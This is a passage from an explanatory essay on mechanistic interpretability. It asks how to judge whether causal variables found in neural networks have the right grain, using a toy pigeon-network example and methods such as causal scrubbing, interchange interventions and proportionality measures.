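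If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore first needs finer features for particular combinations of digits, which only a later stage can merge.

Those finer features affect the answer directly as well as through the coarse one. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 directly raises the scores of answers ending in 5, so it still affects the answer when the later "ends in 5" feature is held fixed. A coarse variable that replaced the digit-pair features would have to include these direct effects, and it would work only if all pairs whose sums end in the same digit affected the answer in the same way.

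Arora and colleagues found similar heuristics automatically in Llama 3.1 8B. They divided the neurons from 10,000 addition problems into 256 clusters, some of which respond to even sums or to sums close to a particular number. For 18 + 24, they tried setting each cluster in the circuit to zero and, separately, doubling it. No single change altered the answer, and the probability of 42 never fell below 70%. Removing one cluster for even sums raised the probabilities of 41 and 43 slightly, to 2.8% and 1.5%, as one would expect if it helped to rule out odd answers. These variables seem real, but each contributes only a little, so an explanation of the sum would need many of them.

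A more compact description may still be possible. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who looked for directions in activation space instead of individual features. A few directions tracked the size of a number and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a model restricted to those directions kept much of its ability to add. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for results that begin with 95, do not fit this description. But the same kind of computation can look like a long list of heuristics in one set of units and a few variables in another, so failing to find a short list of features is weak evidence that no coarse variables exist.

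Patel and colleagues' poor result on arithmetic is weak evidence for a similar reason. They studied a different model, which may do addition differently, but their method would probably have struggled anyway. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from passages of text alone, they mistook the feature for 6 and 9 for a general "ends in 5" feature. They noticed the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The inputs for most other behaviours can't be listed in full, and Ameisen and colleagues expect dozens of features related to refusing a request to be much harder to tell apart.

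## What a measure sensitive to grain would require

Researchers who regroup features need a way to tell whether they have found the right variables. They can't tell from the size of a circuit or the coherence of a group of features. The pigeon network has only eight shades and eight detectors, so we can work out by counting most of what a better measure would need.

### Fixing the behaviour and the inputs

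Whether a distinction matters depends on the effect being explained, as in the example of the three copying heads, so a measure of grain has to rate a description relative to a stated effect.

The measure also has to specify the inputs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two variables, only one of which affects the output. If researchers consider only cases where the two are equal, a higher-level model that attributes the output to the wrong variable still counts as a valid causal abstraction. The mistake shows up only when the two differ. A commenter on the post suggested attaching the condition "the two are equal" to the higher-level model. Someone replied that this would make the model's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism.

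The same could happen with the pigeon network. If every red target were round and every other target square, nobody could tell from those targets whether the network responds to colour or to shape.

### Counting pairs of shades

Suppose the effect is whether the network pecks, and the inputs are the eight shades. A search over circuits covers the 256 subsets of the eight detectors. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight shades into groups, but pruning can produce only 248 of them. Each shade that keeps its detector stays in a group of its own, and all the others share one group. The division into reds and non-reds is not among the 248. A measure of grain therefore has to compare ways of grouping states, and the search has to include groupings that no subset of components produces.

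A grouping can go wrong in two ways. It can separate two shades that have the same effect, which is an idle distinction, or put together two shades that have different effects, which is a missed distinction. If $g(s)$ is the group that contains shade $s$ and $E(s)$ is what the network does when it sees that shade, we count the pairs of shades for which

$$\text{idle: } E(s) = E(t),\ g(s) \neq g(t) \qquad\qquad \text{missed: } E(s) \neq E(t),\ g(s) = g(t)$$

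In 12 of the 28 pairs of shades, the two shades have the same effect, and in the other 16 they have different effects. This score, like the network, is a made-up illustration.

| Description | Components | Idle distinctions | Missed distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Blue detector removed | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Pruned circuit (four red detectors) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Scarlet detector | 1 | 3 | 12 |
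| The variable RED | 1 (a new variable) | 0 | 0 |

If we rank the circuits by component count, the scarlet detector comes first, and it ties with RED if we count RED as a component. The pair score ranks RED first and, if we add the two columns, the scarlet detector last.

Adding the columns can rank descriptions wrongly, though. Suppose only one of the eight shades led to pecking. Putting all eight shades in one group would miss 7 distinctions and have no idle ones, while the full network would miss none and have 21 idle ones. The single group would have the lower total even though it gives no information about which shades lead to pecking. It is better to compare missed distinctions first and use idle distinctions only to break ties.

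The three idle distinctions in the scarlet detector's row are also more serious than the six in the pruned circuit's. The pruned circuit distinguishes scarlet from crimson but pecks at both, whereas the scarlet detector pecks only at scarlet. A full score would count such false dependence on shade as an error, along with missed distinctions.

### Scoring states that no input produces

Comparing inputs does not catch every false dependence. In the version of the network where detectors A and B both respond to any red, a circuit with only A separates reds from non-reds, so it has no idle or missed distinctions. Yet it wrongly implies that switching off A would stop the pecking.

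The error appears if we score the detectors' four on/off states instead of the shades. The network pecks in every state except "both off". The circuit with only A now has two idle distinctions. It also misses one distinction, because it treats "only B on" the same as "both off". A description that includes both detectors has three idle distinctions and misses none, and RED again has no idle or missed distinctions. On real targets A and B always agree, so researchers have to intervene to produce the two states in which only one detector is on.

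### When the best variable is the output itself

RED has a perfect score, but so does PECK, the network's output. The best grouping always puts together exactly those states that have the same effect, so it has one group for each value of the effect. If someone asks why the network pecked, it doesn't help to answer that it was in one of the states that lead to pecking.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the extreme case, a causal model with one hidden variable whose rule is the whole network. Any network can be turned into such a model. The paper also proposes a measure of abstraction, interpretive compression, which is the greatest distance between any two circuits that implement the same interpretation. If researchers allow every possible alignment, every circuit with the right outputs implements the one-variable model,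 so that model has the greatest compression. Maximising abstraction would then produce an empty explanation.

One way to avoid this is to score one part of the network at a time. In the task about two pairs of shapes that Geiger and colleagues use, the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. There are four combinations of matching and non-matching pairs, and grouping them by their effect gives two groups, "true" and "false", which is just the output. But suppose we consider only the neurons that process the first pair. Let $X$ be their joint state and $C$ the state of the neurons for the second pair. We then put two states of $X$ together only if they have the same effect for every state of $C$:

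$$x \sim x' \iff E(do(X = x,\ C = c)) = E(do(X = x',\ C = c)) \ \text{ for all } c$$

This also gives two groups, but now they represent whether the first pair matches. Neither group determines the output, which still depends on the second pair.

Scoring by parts does not help when the computation is a single chain of steps. When a model infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, for example, grouping cities by state gives the same groups as grouping them by capital, because each state has its own capital. To show that the model has separate variables for the state and the answer, researchers need an intervention that separates the two. Arora and colleagues found one when they ablated a cluster that promotes capitals and the model answered "Texas".

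Another way to separate them is to ask a different question. For example, a variable for the state should also affect the answer to a question about the state's governor. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list unification, the ability to connect many observations, among the virtues of a good explanation. They rate circuit research poorly on it because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time. Testing a proposed variable on several behaviours would improve unification and make it harder to pass off one behaviour's output as an explanation.

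### Swapping activations between inputs that agree

Nobody can list every state of an attention head, so in a real network researchers have to test a sample. The existing method that comes closest to testing conditional irrelevance is causal scrubbing, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations researchers can resample without affecting its behaviour. The test works as follows:

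1. Write down a high-level model and match its variables with parts of the network.
2. Choose a base input.
3. Replace every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from a random input.
4. Replace the other activations too, but only with ones from inputs that give the matching high-level variable the same value as the base input does.
5. Compute each replacement activation by applying the same rules to the layers before it, and measure how much of the original performance remains.

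The fourth step matters most for grain. If RED is the hypothesis and the target is scarlet, the researcher can give the four red detectors the values they have for crimson, and the network still pecks. Every other swap between shades that agree on RED also preserves the output. If the hypothesis is that only scarlet matters, the researcher can replace crimson with any shade that is not scarlet, and replacing it with blue stops the pecking. Under this hypothesis, the network keeps the right output only 57% of the time, averaged over all shades and all permitted swaps, including swaps of a shade with itself.

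But causal scrubbing doesn't penalise a hypothesis for including distinctions that make no difference. If the high-level variable has a separate value for each shade, each shade can only be swapped with itself, so the hypothesis passes automatically. A hypothesis can also pass with an irrelevant part in it. If the researcher adds the blue detector to the circuit and gives it its own variable, the swaps keep that variable fixed, so the researcher never finds out that changing it would have made no difference.

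In causal scrubbing, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers use the high-level model only to choose the source inputs and never intervene on it. But Woodward's definition of conditional irrelevance also requires the coarse variable to make a difference, so causal scrubbing needs a companion test that changes that variable.

Interchange interventions provide that test when the base and source inputs give the variable different values and the researcher makes the corresponding change in the high-level model. Interchange intervention accuracy, which Asiaee used to compare pruned networks with the originals, is the proportion of interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

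$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{out}(L_i) = \text{out}(H_{\omega(i)})\}\big]$$

Here $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the high-level model under the translated intervention, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, this reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Eight shades give 64 combinations of base and source. When a researcher swaps the four red detectors together, a model with the variable RED is right in all 64. A model with the variable "scarlet or not" is right in only 40, or 62.5%, because it wrongly predicts no pecking whenever the source is one of the other three reds.

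An average over random combinations can hide failures of conditional irrelevance. If a variable has 50 equally common values, such as the US states, only 2% of random combinations agree on it. A model could fail on all of those and still score 98%. Reporting separate scores for combinations that agree and those that differ would be more informative. Idle distinctions would lower neither score, since a variable with one value per shade would score 100% on both. The tests can rule out groupings that lose dependences or add false ones, but researchers still have to compare the grain of those that remain.

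### Alignments that can fit almost any network

Both tests depend on the alignment between the network and the high-level model, and a flexible enough map can do the work that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

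- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every input produces a different activation in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use only values that arise when the network and the algorithm run on possible inputs, as interchange interventions do. The second condition means that an arbitrarily complex map can recover the exact input from an activation and compute the value the algorithm would assign. The third means that the map can then produce a new activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. They argue that the conditions are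 reasonable, and prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely meet the second one before training.

Their experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. On a version of the shapes task with vectors of numbers, they compared maps that used individual neurons, rotations and similar linear maps, and non-linear maps that used a separate, invertible neural network. With linear maps, accuracy for some algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are easier to find earlier. With the non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy.

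They found something similar on the indirect object task, in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the indirect object was the first or second name. Non-linear maps aligned it almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps still aligned the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately. These networks don't meet the fifth condition, so the problem also arises where the theorem doesn't apply.

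The theorem guarantees only that a map exists. One algorithm for the shapes task stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a non-linear map that was too small. More importantly, the maps for the indirect object task worked on new sentences with names from the training sentences but failed on sentences with new names.

This failure suggests that one way to limit the alignment is to test it on inputs unlike those used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion through philosophical argument. They compare the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of computation would make almost any physical system implement almost any program. If the aim is only to control one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to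 accept even a strange alignment, because it provides that control. But people who explain a model usually also want to predict what it will do in new cases, and for that the alignment has to use representations that the model uses.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two others when the currency changes. In the network that learned the shapes task, earlier researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in sets of whole neurons, but a rotation was enough to reveal them. These results make linear maps a sensible first choice, although Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that the right restriction may differ between kinds of system.

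Sutter and colleagues found that as their 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the largest non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. They find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linearity. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Where researchers have no good reason to assume linearity, Sutter and colleagues recommend studying the trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, but they admit that nobody has a principled way to balance the two.

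Researchers could partly address this by running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If a map is as accurate there, its accuracy on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the variable. They could also report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy. Without some penalty for complex maps, a measure of grain would favour very short high-level models whose complexity is hidden in the map.

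### Measures that already exist

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, offer the most direct measure of proportionality. It compares the information that a cause gives about an effect with the information needed to specify them both:

$$\text{PROP}(E, \hat{C}) = \frac{I(E; \hat{C})}{H(E, \hat{C})}$$

The hat on $C$ means that interventions set the cause. $I$ is the average number of bits that learning the cause gives about the effect, and $H$ is the number of bits needed to specify both. The measure is 1 when the values of the cause and effect match one to one, and 0 when the cause gives no information about the effect. It therefore falls when the cause leaves the effect uncertain or has idle values.

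In one of Gebharter and Eronen's examples, a low-level cause has four equally likely values, and a high-level cause groups them into two pairs. If the effect has two values that match the pairs, the high-level cause scores 1 for proportionality and the low-level cause scores 0.5. If the effect has four values, one for each low-level value, the scores reverse. They conclude that only evidence about a particular case can settle which level is more proportional.

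If all eight shades are equally common, this measure ranks the explanations of the pigeon network in the same order as the pair score does. RED scores 1, the pruned circuit 0.5, the full network 0.33 and the scarlet detector about 0.10. PECK also scores 1, so the measure doesn't rule out an explanation that merely restates the output. It also includes no penalty for the alignment.

Ranking causes by proportionality also doesn't always put accuracy before economy. Gebharter and Eronen construct a case in which the high-level cause is slightly more proportional than the low-level one (0.085 against 0.069) but gives less information about the effect. They measure that information by specificity, $I(E;\hat{C})/H(E)$, the share of uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes, which is 0.158 for the high-level cause and 0.195 for the low-level one.

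Gebharter and Eronen think that explanatory power depends on specificity rather than proportionality, when explaining means answering questions about what would happen if things were different. A high-level cause can never be more specific than the low-level states it depends on, so in their view it can never explain better than they do. They add that Woodward effectively gave up proportionality by dropping the ban on idle values from (P*). Their argument supports the view that a fine-grained circuit is no worse an explanation than a coarser-grained one. A sensible way to combine the two measures would be to first require that the coarse variable be as specific as the fine one, and then compare their proportionality.

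The proportionality measure rates a grouping that someone has already proposed. Causal feature learning, which Chalupka and colleagues developed, meets the requirement to search over groupings, and it uses the rule that Eberhardt and colleagues adopted for proportionality. But if researchers apply it to a whole network and its final output, it only recovers the output's own categories. They would have to apply it to one stage at a time, with good estimates of how a vast number of activation patterns at each stage affect the next.

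Description length measures how many bits it takes to write an explanation down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation. But it isn't always clear what counts as one entity, and a very complex entity counts the same as a simple one. They report that judging learned features by description length, instead of by how few were active, helped prevent features from splitting into needlessly specific ones and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size. Both problems concern grain, and counting active features had not solved them.

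For the pigeon network, one could count the bits needed to record which state a description assigns to each target, then add the bits needed to correct the description's predictions.

| Description | Bits for the state | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pruned circuit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Scarlet detector | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| RED | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One group for all shades | 0 | 1 | 1 |

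(The scarlet detector's total reflects rounding.) RED ties for first with a description that puts every shade in one group and relies entirely on the corrections. The scarlet detector also beats the pruned circuit, although it gets three shades wrong. So description length, used in this way, needs a separate limit on errors. The total should also include the bits for the alignment, which would penalise the elaborate maps that Sutter and colleagues learned. The result will still depend on the language of the explanation, since "red" is short only in a language that already has a word for it.

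The last candidate is the length of a proof. In the compact proofs approach, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider especially promising, researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They judge the explanation by how close that figure is to the true accuracy and by how little computation the proof takes. Someone with no explanation can get an exact figure by running the network on every possible input, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation helps if it lets one argument cover many inputs. For the pigeon network, "any red detector is enough" would replace four separate cases.

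Useful groupings therefore shorten the proof, but its length also includes the work of justifying the alignment, because the proof must establish that the grouped states behave alike. An arbitrary map that works only by looking up each input would save little or no computation. But a guarantee about accuracy concerns inputs and outputs, so it does not by itself show what would happen if someone overwrote an activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

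A measure of grain should also give the same result for two networks that run the same algorithm, even if one uses more components. Sun and Toneva cite work by Tigges and colleagues on the indirect object task, which found that circuits in larger Pythia models needed more components, although the interpretation stayed the same. Someone who preferred smaller circuits would rate the same explanation as worse for the larger model.

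Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If neither is consistently closer, the score, called congruity, is close to 1. On the indirect object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

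They also built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. So the score may be able to detect that several algorithms are versions of one coarser procedure, though it does not identify the variables in that procedure.
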